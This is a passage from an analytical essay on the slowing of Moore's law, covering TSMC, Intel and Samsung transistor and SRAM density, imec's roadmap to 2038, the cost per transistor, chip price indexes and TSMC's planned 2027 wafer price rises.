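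Cells also need supporting circuits to read and write data. *IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025) gives the example of TSMC's 7 nm process, where a square millimetre of SRAM holds 25.0 megabits. The cells take up 0.027 µm² each, or 0.675 mm² in total, and the supporting circuits fill the rest. This overhead differs from node to node, so memory can become denser even if the cell stays the same size.

A chip's average density is its transistor count divided by its area. Apple's A14 phone chip (unrelated to TSMC's A14 node) has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm², or 134 MTr/mm². Bohr considered such figures meaningless for comparing processes, because cache size and performance targets change them so much. Adding cache to an N5 chip raises its average density without any improvement in the process. Adding analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages, lowers it.

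The three measures therefore give different results even when each is taken correctly. Intel also had a commercial interest in the one it preferred. When it revived the formula in March 2017, it reported 100.8 MTr/mm² for its own 10 nm node and about half that for rival 10 nm processes, according to *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (Merritt, 2017). The formula has remained credible despite this interest because outsiders can check the results with a microscope.

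### Why foundry figures run high

TSMC has said that N5's logic is 1.7 to 1.84 times as dense as N7's. Analysts multiplied N7's known density by a number in that range to estimate N5's at 171 MTr/mm². No N5 chip came close to that density, and the measured cells are only 1.52 times as dense as N7's.

Angstronomics traces the difference to TSMC's method, which compares the area of the same processor core, Arm's Cortex-A72, on the old and new nodes. A designer can make a core faster by using larger cells, or smaller by accepting a lower speed, so TSMC can choose which combinations of speed and area to compare. The method does include the wiring of a real design, but in this case finished phone chips matched the cell formula and not the advertised gain.

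Chips built for speed fall further below the headline figure. N5's high-performance cells have more fins (the raised strips of silicon that carry the current), so they are 280 nm tall and have a density of only 92 MTr/mm². That is a third less than the density of the densest cells, and close to the average for NVIDIA's H100.

TSMC also publishes a "chip density" for an imaginary chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. This figure is usually lower than the logic density because SRAM and analog circuits shrink less, and it is a better guide to the density a buyer gets.

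### TSMC from N7 to A14

For N3E, the version of N3 that most customers use, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) calculates 215.6 MTr/mm² from a gate pitch of 48 nm and a cell height of 143 nm. This is 1.57 times the N5 figure, close to the 1.6 times that TSMC claims.

N2 is harder, because TSMC states only that chip density rose by more than 1.15 times. The logic gain can be inferred from the mix. Suppose analog circuits don't shrink at all and SRAM becomes 1.1 times as dense, the gain that TSMC reports. If logic becomes L times as dense, a chip that used to occupy one unit of area now occupies

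0.5/L + 0.3/1.1 + 0.2 = 1/1.15

which gives L of about 1.26. The same calculation works for A14. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025) quotes TSMC's Kevin Zhang on a logic gain of 1.23 and a chip gain of at least 1.2, and the formula yields 1.19.

The doubling times in the table combine each gain with the interval between nodes.

| Step | Years | Logic gain | Logic doubling time | SRAM gain | SRAM doubling time |
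|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2 | 1.52× | 3.3 years | 1.29× | 5.5 years |
| N5 to N3E | 2.6 | 1.57× | 4.0 years | none | – |
| N3E to N2 | 3 | about 1.26× | about 9 years | 1.10× | 22 years |
| N2 to A14 (plan) | 2 to 3 | 1.23× | 7 to 10 years | 1.28× | 6 to 8 years |

The SRAM gains are based on cell area in the first two rows and on whole memory arrays in the last two. The intervals use the official start of N3 in December 2022, although N3E followed about a year later. Using N3E's own start would change the logic doubling times in the middle rows from 4 years to about 5 and from 9 years to about 7.

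From N7 to N2, logic density tripled in 7.7 years, a doubling time of 4.8 years. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* (Martins and Kobylinska) cites a TechInsights estimate of 313 MTr/mm² for N2, which would shorten the doubling time to 4.3 years. But 313 is 1.45 times WikiChip's figure for N3E, a far larger increase than TSMC advertises, so the two estimates are probably based on different cells.

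N2's switch to gate-all-around transistors does not seem to fully explain its small density gain. Angstronomics compares N2's conservative dimensions to those of TSMC's 16 nm node, which also introduced a new type of transistor and added little density. But if the new transistor were the only cause, density gains should recover at A14, and TSMC promises a slightly smaller logic gain there than the one inferred for N2. The company has not lowered its plans since. It will present A14 at a conference on 12 December 2026, and IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that the paper gives a chip density gain of about 20%, with yield as expected.

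Refinements between full nodes add little density. A16, with backside power delivery, will be 8–10% denser than N2P at chip level, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). On TSMC's roadmap, A13 follows A14 by a year and adds 6% in logic density.

### The stall in SRAM

Before 3 nm production began, Gwennap expected TSMC's memory (SRAM) density to rise by a factor of somewhat less than 1.3, and TSMC had promised 1.2. At a conference in December 2022, TSMC disclosed that the memory cell in its original N3 process was only 5% smaller than N5's, and that N3E's cell was the same size as N5's. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) covered the disclosure under a headline about the possible death of SRAM.

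The article illustrates this with a hypothetical chip of ten billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On TSMC's 16 nm node, the chip measures 255 mm² and SRAM occupies 17.6% of it. On N5, the chip shrinks to 56 mm², with 12.6 mm² of SRAM. On N3, the logic shrinks further but the SRAM stays at 12.6 mm², so it takes up nearly 30% of a 44 mm² chip. Each node that shrinks logic but not SRAM increases the share of the chip that does not benefit from scaling. The effect is worst for designs that keep most of their data in on-chip memory, such as those of some AI chip startups.

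SRAM stalled because the main method of shrinking logic doesn't work on it. As gate pitch became harder to reduce, engineers made standard cells shorter, for example by giving each transistor fewer fins. This is one form of design-technology co-optimization, in which process engineers and circuit designers change the cell and the process together. TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* explains that SRAM cells can't be shrunk this way, and dates the gap between logic and memory scaling to 2018.

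At N2 the SRAM cell was still 0.021 µm², according to TSMC's research page *Memory*. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had reported about 0.0175 µm² before the details came out. But the array became denser and now holds 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times as many as on the previous node. According to Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, TSMC made the surrounding circuits smaller and packed more cells into each array. By Jones's method, cells now fill about 80% of the area, up from 67.5% on N7. Filling the rest with cells of the same size would increase density by at most another 25%.

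TSMC's A14 process should shrink the SRAM cell to less than 0.017 µm². 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) describes this as the end of an eight-year standstill. IT之家 gives the resulting array density as 48 megabits per square millimetre. Memory would then improve faster than logic, which is unusual. The recovery would still be modest, because a single 1.28-fold improvement after eight years with almost no change in the cell leaves SRAM far behind any version of Moore's law.

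### Intel and Samsung

Intel's densities rose in larger and rarer steps.

| Step | Years | Density (MTr/mm²) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm to 10 nm | 5 | 37.5 to 100.8 | 3.5 years |
| Intel 10 nm family to Intel 4, fast cells | 4 | 60.5 to 123.4 | 3.9 years |
| Intel 10 nm to 18A, densest cells | 6 | 100.8 to 238 | 4.8 years |
| Samsung 4 nm (4LPE) to SF2 | about 4 | 136.5 to 231 | about 5 years |

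The second row overstates Intel's progress. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* explains that Intel had widened the gate pitch of its fast cells to 60 nm in later versions of 10 nm, which made them faster but cut their density by a tenth. The doubling at Intel 4 is measured against these less dense cells. Intel 4 was only 1.22 times as dense as the densest 10 nm cells, partly because Intel never gave it a high-density set of cells. AnandTech's *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail* reports that its SRAM cell shrank to 0.77 times the old size, so memory density rose by a factor of 1.3 in the same four years.

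The densities of 18A and SF2 are TechInsights estimates, which may be based on slightly different cells from the older figures. Both are well below the firm's estimate of 313 for N2. In memory density, however, Intel has caught up with TSMC. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that the densest arrays on 18A and N2 both hold 38.1 megabits per square millimetre and use cells of the same size.

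Since the late 2010s, logic density has doubled every four to five years at three companies with very different production records, so Intel's troubles at 10 nm can't explain the similar doubling times.

### A projection from 2012

NVIDIA's GK110, the largest GPU of 2012, is a convenient baseline for measuring how far the industry has fallen behind a two-year doubling. It had 7.1 billion transistors on about 550 mm², or 12.9 MTr/mm². Doubling every two years would multiply both the transistor count and the density by 90.5 (2^6.5) after thirteen years and by 128 after fourteen.

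For comparison, the table uses NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra of 2025, with 208 billion transistors, and Rubin of 2026, with 336 billion. Each has two main dies, whose areas NVIDIA doesn't publish, so the densities assume that each die fills the largest field a lithography machine can expose, 858 mm². The true densities could be slightly higher, or lower if the transistor count includes smaller dies in the package.

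| | GK110, 2012 | Projected 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | Projected 2026 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTr/mm² | 12.9 | 1,170 | about 121 | 1,650 | about 196 |
| Transistors per package | 7.1 billion | 643 billion | 208 billion | 909 billion | 336 billion |

The number of transistors per square millimetre falls short of the projection by a factor of nearly ten for Blackwell Ultra and about eight for Rubin. The shortfall in transistors per package is only a factor of about three. From 2012 to 2026, density doubled every 3.6 years and transistors per package doubled every 2.5 years.

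Slower manufacturing progress accounts for only part of the density gap. Intel's 22 nm process, the best available in 2012, had 15.3 MTr/mm² by Bohr's formula. Doubling every two years would have raised the best density to about 1,380 by 2025, but N2 has 270 to 313, depending on the estimate, a shortfall of a factor of 4.4 to 5.1. The remaining factor of about two in Blackwell Ultra's gap comes from NVIDIA's choice of process. GK110 used a 28 nm process that was then nearly new, whereas Blackwell Ultra uses a refined version of N5, a node from 2020. Rubin recovered some of the loss by moving to the N3 family.

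### More silicon per package

The number of transistors in a package grew 29-fold from GK110 to Blackwell Ultra, because density increased 9.4-fold and silicon area 3.1-fold. Most of the extra area came from adding a second die, since a single die can't be larger than the exposure field.

Joining two dies is also better than printing one enormous die, even if a machine could print it. Under the yield formula from the account of Intel's 18A, with an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 20% of 16 cm² dies with no spare circuits would be flawless, compared with 45% of 8 cm² dies. The manufacturer can test the smaller dies before assembly and pair good ones with good ones, so the usable share of the silicon more than doubles. But the paired dies need very dense connections between them, which packaging provides through a layer of fine wiring underneath.

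TSMC plans much larger packages, which it measures in reticles (a reticle is the area of a single full exposure). Converge Digest reports that a 9.5-reticle package, with room for up to 12 stacks of memory, will be in volume production in 2027. According to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company unveils A13 process*, packages of more than 14 reticles will follow in 2029, along with a 40-reticle system that occupies most of a wafer. TSMC also expects to be able to stack one A14 die on top of another in 2029.

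Growth from 9.5 to 14 reticles in two years is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 years. If processors kept the same share of the package and density doubled every eight years, the number of transistors per package would double about every 2.5 years (growth rates add, and 1/3.6 + 1/8 is about 1/2.5). The recent pace could therefore continue for a few years even if smaller transistors contributed very little.

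The package count is therefore a weak test of Moore's law, because it depends on how much silicon a customer is willing to buy and cool. Cerebras, which makes a single processor out of an entire wafer, put four trillion transistors on one wafer in 2024. That is six times the 2025 projection from GK110, but the density was only about 87 MTr/mm². Whether the extra silicon yields a matching amount of computation depends on how fast data can move between the dies.

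### What the industry expected in 2013

Until 2016 the chip industry published joint forecasts, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The 2013 edition is useful to check because it gave dimensions for particular years. It projected that an SRAM cell would have an area of 0.024 µm² in 2019, 0.015 µm² in 2021 and 0.006 µm² in 2025.

TSMC kept up with the roadmap at first. Its N7 process had a cell of 0.027 µm² in 2018, slightly ahead of schedule, and N5 was close to schedule in 2020 with 0.021 µm². Then the cell stopped shrinking, and by 2025 it was 3.5 times as large as the roadmap had projected.

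The same edition's forecast for wire spacing was much closer. It projected 20 nm in 2025, or a half-spacing of 10 nm, while imec gives 22 nm for the 2 nm class and Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* gives 24–26 nm. Every SRAM area in the forecast is about 60 times the square of the half-spacing, so the forecasters assumed that memory cells would shrink in proportion to the wires. At a half-spacing of 12 nm, that rule gives 0.009 µm², less than half the real size. The forecasters overestimated how much smaller circuits would get as wire spacing shrank.

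### The case against a slowdown, and how it fared

As late as 2021, there was a good argument that Moore's law had not slowed at all. Transistor density on the newest chips had risen more than 30 million-fold in 50 years, doubling about every 2.5 years. That pace changed little even when Dennard scaling ended or when EUV machines arrived many years late. Experts had predicted the end of Moore's law so often that their predictions were an industry joke by 2000, and density had since risen roughly 300-fold. On this view, anyone who predicts the end again needs a better reason than earlier forecasters had.

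The argument also relied on the industry's plans and on physics. The successor to the ITRS projected that ordinary shrinking would continue until about 2028, reaching around 1,000 MTr/mm², 20 times the density of the GPUs then on sale. Even at that density, a transistor would occupy a square about 120 atoms wide, and designers had barely begun to use the space above it. Makers of flash memory already sold chips with 144 layers, which made stacking a hundred layers of logic seem less extreme. The optimists admitted that the trend could still end, perhaps suddenly, as Dennard scaling had.

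If density had doubled every 2.5 years from N5's 137.6 MTr/mm² in 2020, it would have reached about 650 MTr/mm² by the end of 2025. N2 reached less than half of that. The plans implied 1,000 MTr/mm² for 2028, but A14 should have between 335 and 385. The Rubin GPU, at about 196 MTr/mm², is four times as dense as the GPUs of 2020. GPUs would need to become five times denser within two years to achieve the full 20-fold increase by 2028.

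So this warning was correct, at least for density. A change in the last few points takes time to show up in a line fitted to 50 years of data, and N5 was the most recent node when people made the argument. The physical part of the argument still holds, since nothing about N3 or N2 suggests that transistors have reached their smallest possible size, but that doesn't determine how quickly chipmakers will shrink them further.

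### imec's roadmap to 2038

The research institute imec publishes the most detailed projections of future chip generations. Tom's Hardware lists the gate pitch and cell height for each generation in imec's 2026 roadmap. Multiplying the two gives a unit area, and comparing that area across generations gives the expected change in density.

| Node class | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Unit area | Density gain |
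|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.22× |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.26× |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | about 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.23× |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | about 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 1.25× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 1.38× |

On imec's dates, density rises 3.2-fold in 13 years, doubling every 7.6 years. At Moore's pace it would rise 90-fold. The first step nearly matches TSMC's promise for A14. That is some reason to take the later steps seriously, although imec's dates are research goals. In Mujtaba's account of an imec roadmap, A3 comes in 2040, and the dates mark the end of development, with production later. On those dates, the doubling time is closer to nine years.

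Gate pitch stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5, so nearly all the gain has to come from shorter cells. The main way to shorten them is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Logic circuits pair n-type and p-type transistors, one of which conducts when the other is off. Today the two sit side by side with a gap between them. A CFET stacks them, so the pair needs less height in the cell. imec expects the CFET to become a candidate for production at A7 and considers backside power delivery essential for it.

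Mujtaba reports that CFETs should be 1.6 to 1.8 times as dense as ordinary gate-all-around transistors. The cell dimensions imply that density rises by a factor of only 1.23 in one generation, from A10 to A7, and by 1.53 from A10 to A5. Even if CFETs multiplied all the gains in the table by another 1.8, density would double only every five years.

Laboratories have built working CFETs at realistic sizes. In 2024, TSMC presented an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, with a gate pitch of 48 nm. The VLSI Symposium's 2026 programme includes CFETs at 45 nm that run on 0.3 to 1 volt. A processor would require billions of working transistors instead of an inverter's two. Stacking transistors also makes them harder to cool, because they release their heat in half the area and heat from the lower one has to travel farther to reach the cooler.

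Printing such small cells may require better lithography. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), which describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Current EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, and the new High-NA machines have 0.55. With the same 13.5 nm light, features can be 40% smaller, and one exposure can replace two or more. But High-NA optics shrink the pattern by different amounts in the two directions, so each exposure covers only half the usual field, or 429 mm². A GPU die of today's size would need two precisely aligned exposures, or the designer would have to split it into smaller dies.

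Companies disagree about when the machines will be worthwhile. imec expects chipmakers to use them for A14, and Intel plans to use them for 14A. TSMC will make its own A14 without them, according to All About Industries' *TSMC Announces A14 Manufacturing Process for 2028*. imec thinks chipmakers might need a further generation of machines, called Hyper-NA, for A3.

After that, the roadmap replaces silicon in the channel, the part of the transistor that carries the current. The gate controls a thinner channel better, so it can be shorter without more leakage. But electrons move poorly through silicon only a few nanometres thick. Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulphide form sheets three atoms thick that still conduct reasonably well. Mujtaba projects the first node to use them for 2043 and the next for 2046. Manufacturers would first have to learn to grow these sheets without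 flaws across a whole wafer and to attach metal contacts with low resistance.

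## The cost of a transistor

Higher density makes transistors cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises more slowly than the number of working transistors on it. Moore's 1965 article was largely about the cost per transistor, which then fell by 20 to 30% a year for decades. It has barely fallen on TSMC's recent nodes.

### From a wafer to a working transistor

The calculation needs four quantities:

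cost per working transistor = wafer price ÷ (usable area × transistor density × yield)

A standard wafer is 300 mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm². Rectangular chips leave gaps at the edge of the round wafer, so only about 640 chips of 100 mm² fit, covering 64,000 mm². Assuming 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of the chips work, which leaves about 57,900 mm² of good silicon.

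TSMC negotiates wafer prices privately, so outsiders can only estimate them. A 2020 model from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, puts the price at $9,346 for an N7 wafer and $16,988 for an N5 wafer. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reports rumours that an N3E wafer costs about 35% more than an N5 wafer, which would be about $22,900 if CSET's N5 figure is right.

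The cost of factories gives a rough guide to the price of an N2 wafer. The consultant Bajarin estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026) that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion on N5 and $28–30 billion on N2. If wafer prices rose in the same proportion, an N2 wafer would cost about $30,000–32,000.

| Node | Wafer price | Basis of the price | Logic density (MTr/mm²) | Cost per billion working transistors |
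|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | $9,346 | 2020 model | 90.5 | $1.78 |
| N5 | $16,988 | 2020 model | 137.6 | $2.13 |
| N3E | about $22,900 | 35% above N5 | 215.6 | $1.83 |
| N2 | about $30,000–32,000 | scaled from factory cost | about 272 | $1.91–2.03 |

The cost rises by 20% at N5, falls by 14% at N3E and rises again by 4–11% at N2. If it had kept falling by even 20% a year, the low end of the old rate, it would have dropped from $1.78 in 2020 to about $0.58 by the end of 2025.

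These figures are sensitive to the inputs. CSET estimated that a GPU of about 600 mm² would cost $233 on N7 and $238 on N5, only 2% more. Dividing the wafer prices by those costs gives 40 good chips per wafer on N7 and 71 on N5, which implies that N5 is about 1.8 times as dense. TSMC advertised a similar gain, but the measured gain was 1.52 times. The wafer prices are also open to dispute, because SemiWiki modelled TSMC's factories one by one and found capital costs per wafer that match CSET's at 90 nm but differ increasingly on smaller nodes.

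The table also makes N3E look better than it is, because it covers only logic. Patel and Ahmad expected most real chips to become only about 30% denser, so the cost per transistor would rise by 4%. They predicted that designers would avoid this by moving only the logic to N3 and leaving memory and analog circuits on separate, cheaper dies. They considered even the best case, a saving of about 15%, the weakest improvement from any major process in more than 50 years.

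Bajarin's own estimates are for a large AI chip, and they are higher: about $5.4 per billion transistors on N5 and about $11 on A16, with a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. Large chips cost more per transistor because each is more likely to contain a defect. An increase is plausible, but more expensive factories can't explain a doubling. A16 should be about 1.6 times as dense as N5 for a whole chip, so the cost per unit area of working silicon would have to more than triple, while the factory cost per wafer slightly less than doubles. Low early yields, which normally improve, probably account for much of the difference.

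### How transistors used to get cheaper

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, attributes the long decline in the cost of a transistor to two trends. Each new node halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slightly over the long run. Halving the cost of a transistor every three years, the usual interval until the mid-1990s, lowers it by 21% a year, and halving it every two years lowers it by almost 30%.

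Processing costs stayed low partly because wafers got larger. Each node needed more steps and more expensive machines, but the industry occasionally moved to a larger wafer, which spread the cost of each step over more chips. The last such change, from 200 mm to 300 mm, came around 2002. Intel expected 450 mm wafers at its 22 nm node, but they never arrived. By Intel's figures, the cost of processing a square millimetre of wafer rose 2.5-fold between its 130 nm and 14 nm nodes.

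### The claim of a stall at 28 nm

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. The first 28 nm graphics chips appeared in 2011, and Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates TSMC's 28 nm mass production to 2012. Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, repeated the claim at an engineering conference in 2023, with a slide stating that cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen".

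Shah's slide charted the price of 100 million logic gates on successive nodes. Tom's Hardware describes the price as rising since 2012, while TechSpot's *Google IT hardware manager says Moore's Law has been dead* describes it as flat, which matches the slide.

Or-Bach's company promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking, so he had a reason to announce the end of cheaper transistors. But Flamm reports that NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom also complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or not at all. NVIDIA and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation for graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that transistors cost more at 14 nm, though it was against the company's interest to say so.

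Intel was the main exception. In 2015 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by 38% from 22 nm to 14 nm, or 19% a year. Flamm doubts these figures because Intel had also revised its figures for earlier years. Its 2012 presentation had shown costs falling by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and then by 18% a year. The 2015 version showed falls of only 12–18% a year for the same period, which made the decline at 14 nm look like an acceleration. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from the density of finished chips to a theoretical density that ignores the extra space real wiring needs. Intel also forecast that transistors at 10 nm would be 41% cheaper than at 14 nm. Because 10 nm was delayed until 2019, that works out to less than 10% a year.

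Scale can explain why Intel's costs might have fallen while its rivals' customers saw theirs rise. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, which cost $450,000–700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10–18 million at 14 nm. Spread over 5,000 wafers, a 14 nm set adds $2,000–3,600 per wafer, compared with roughly $6,200–10,000 for processing the wafer. Over 500 wafers, it adds $20,000–36,000 per wafer. Intel could sell hundreds of millions of processors a year from a few designs, but a small company could not. So a chart that includes masks and design can show rising costs at the same node where a chart of processing costs alone shows a fall.

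### Inflation, yield and margins

If a price stays flat in dollars for eleven years while inflation runs at 2.5% a year, it falls 24% in real terms. This weakens the 28 nm claim somewhat, but the decline is still much slower than the old trend, which would have produced a larger fall in about a year.

Inflation also raises the cost of making wafers. In Hutcheson's example, it raises costs by 8.2% in two years while density rises by only 7%, so transistors become slightly more expensive. A 7% gain is typical of a refinement such as A13, not a full node. N2's logic density gain of about 26% would easily exceed general inflation, but it doesn't reduce the cost per transistor in the table above because wafer prices have risen much faster than inflation. Hutcheson expected this, calling 8.2% optimistic.

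Transistors also get cheaper as a node ages, partly because defects become rarer. For a chip of 1 cm², cutting defects from 0.4 to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the yield from 67% to 90% and cuts the cost per transistor by about a quarter. The machines also get cheaper to use once the foundry has written off their purchase price. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* gives this as one reason N5 was so expensive in 2020, when TSMC had been making it for only a few months. A wafer on the older 16 nm node cost $3,984 at the time. WikiChip Fuse's hypothetical chip of ten billion transistors occupies 255 mm² on 16 nm and 56 mm² on N5, so its raw silicon would have cost about $14.40 on 16 nm and $13.50 on N5. Choosing N5 over 16 nm would therefore have saved a buyer almost nothing at 2020 prices, though the saving would have been larger compared with the launch price of 16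 nm years earlier.

Finally, the result depends on the foundry's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs). If the margin rises from 50% to 66%, the price rises by 47% even if production costs stay the same. The table above uses prices, so it shows the stall that customers face but can't show how much of it comes from manufacturing.

### The dispute over price indexes

Economists have looked for the slowdown in the quality-adjusted prices of finished chips. The US producer price index for microprocessors fell about 50% a year in the late 1990s but only 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argues that the official index had become inaccurate. The paper's own index fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official one fell 8%.

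The official price index compares the price of the same model over time. That worked when Intel cut the price of an old processor as soon as a better one appeared. But during the 2000s Intel's list prices became "much stickier", as Byrne and colleagues put it. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later adds one that is 25% faster, also for $300. If the old chip's price stays the same, the index doesn't change, even though $300 now buys more computing.

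Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how a chip's price depends on its qualities and then measures how the price of a fixed level of quality changes. They measured quality only by benchmark performance and used list prices only from each model's first four quarters on sale, before unpublished discounts could make them misleading.

Flamm built a hedonic index from the same Intel price lists and also found a slowdown, with prices falling only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He included many more chip characteristics, such as the number of cores, memory size and power use, because these affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs. In a simulated market where quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, controlling only for speed produced an apparent fall of $75. He also cites Sawyer and So, who kept Byrne and colleagues' early prices but added chip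 characteristics, and found much smaller declines.

Flamm's answer to the problem of hidden discounts is weaker. He compared list prices with retail prices for 163 processors and found no change in their relationship after 2006. But the data end in 2010, and the two indexes differ most after that.

Flamm's benchmark data suggest an answer between the two. From 2005 to 2016, Intel's desktop processors became 17–25% faster each year. If new models launched at about the same prices as the ones they replaced, the price of a given level of performance fell by 15–20% a year. A fall of 43% a year would require performance per dollar to rise by 75% a year, far more than the benchmarks show. The official index probably exaggerated the slowdown, but some slowdown remains after correcting it.

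Intel's prices are an imperfect guide to manufacturing cost because the company set out to raise its profit margins after 2010, when its rival AMD was weak. Price declines also slowed for products with more competition. Flamm reports that memory prices fell less than half as fast after 2011 as in earlier decades. Quality-adjusted prices of foundry wafers fell by 16% in 2005 and by 8% in 2010.

### Factories, machines and researchers

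Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Recent growth has been slower. In *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*, Sims reports Gelsinger as saying that the cost rose from about $10 billion to $20 billion in seven or eight years. Bajarin's figures for N5 and N2 imply that the cost for the same number of wafers doubles every six to seven years.

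Factory cost per wafer matters more than the price of a whole factory, which may be higher only because the factory is larger. A factory that makes 50,000 wafers a month produces three million over five years at full output, so it costs about $5,300 per wafer on N5 and $9,300–10,000 on N2. The cost is higher on N2 partly because TSMC can reuse less of its old equipment. Bajarin estimates that 60–70% was reused in the last major transition and expects far less now, because gate-all-around transistors and backside power need different machines.

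EUV lithography machines are the most famous expense, but they are a fairly small part of the total. Tom's Hardware reported that each machine cost about $120 million in 2020 and that a fab needs one per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafers it processes a month. Spread over five years of production, that is about $44 per layer on each wafer. N5 has up to 14 EUV layers, so the machines account for up to about $620 of a $16,988 wafer.

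The newer High-NA machines cost $300–400 million, according to Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate*. At the same speed and over the same five years, one High-NA exposure would cost $111–148 in machine time. Using it to replace two ordinary exposures, which together cost $89, would therefore lose money, while replacing three, which cost $133, would roughly break even. Each exposure avoided also saves a mask and several other processing steps, but High-NA's smaller field may mean more exposures per wafer.

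This helps explain why TSMC is waiting to adopt High-NA. On the company's October 2026 earnings call, its chairman, Wei, said it would adopt High-NA in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. He denied that adopting it later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage. TSMC made a similar choice with N3E, relaxing some dimensions to cut the number of EUV layers from 25 to 19. This reduced density slightly but made the process cheaper and improved yields.

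Research has also become more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares the growth of transistor counts with the number of researchers at chip companies, which it approximates by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Keeping the pace constant had therefore required research effort to double about every ten years, and only a few very large companies can still afford the amount now needed. The paper assumes a steady rate of growth, so it doesn't show that Moore's law had slowed by 2014.

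### Scarcity and the price rises for 2027

In July 2026, news outlets reported that TSMC would raise prices in 2027. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* puts the increase at up to 10%. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports a base increase of 5–10% on advanced nodes, plus a premium of 10–15% for customers who want more high-performance chips than they originally ordered.

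Later reports gave larger increases. In October, 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) relayed a Korean claim that prices for the most advanced wafers would rise by another 6–8% on top of an increase of 10–20%. This claim is third-hand and the least reliable of the figures. By November, TSMC and other foundries had notified Taiwanese chip designers of increases ranging from 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year*.

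TSMC denies exploiting the shortage, and a spokesperson called the decision to raise prices "not opportunistic" (Sohail, *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, 2026). The company's costs for materials, equipment and new factories in the United States, Japan and Germany are rising (박, *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*, 2026). Its gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 as N2 production grew. The Arizona factories lower the margin by nearly two percentage points this year and could lower it by three or four in the next few years (虎嗅网, *日赚17亿，台积电还担心钱不够花*, 2026).

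But with a margin of 66.4%, production accounts for only $33.60 of every $100 that customers pay. If every production cost rose by 10%, TSMC could keep its profit per wafer constant by raising prices 3.4%. A 10% price increase brings in about three times that much. 虎嗅网 also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the 2027 increases will lift the margin to nearly 70%, which couldn't happen if the increases only covered higher costs.

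The 10–15% premium for extra orders is clearer evidence of scarcity, since an additional wafer of the same design shouldn't cost that much more to make. Wei himself has named TSMC's wafer supply as the bottleneck for AI, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). But TSMC's gross margin also has to pay for research and new factories, and the company is investing $60–64 billion this year, partly to relieve the shortage.

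When the price of an existing node rises, customers get no density gain to offset it, so a 10% rise makes each transistor 10% more expensive. In the past, nodes usually became cheaper as they aged. The part of the increase that comes from scarcity could reverse once enough new factories open, but Wei expects the shortage to last until at least 2027, and the extra N3 factory TSMC has announced in Tainan won't start volume production until the first half of 2028.

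## Measured growth in computation per dollar

Transistors have barely become cheaper on TSMC's recent nodes, but buyers of AI chips still get more computation for their money with each generation. Estimates of the doubling time for GPU computation per dollar range from 1.7 years to nearly five. Much of that spread comes from which chips researchers count, which price they use and how they measure speed.

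### The slow trend of 2017

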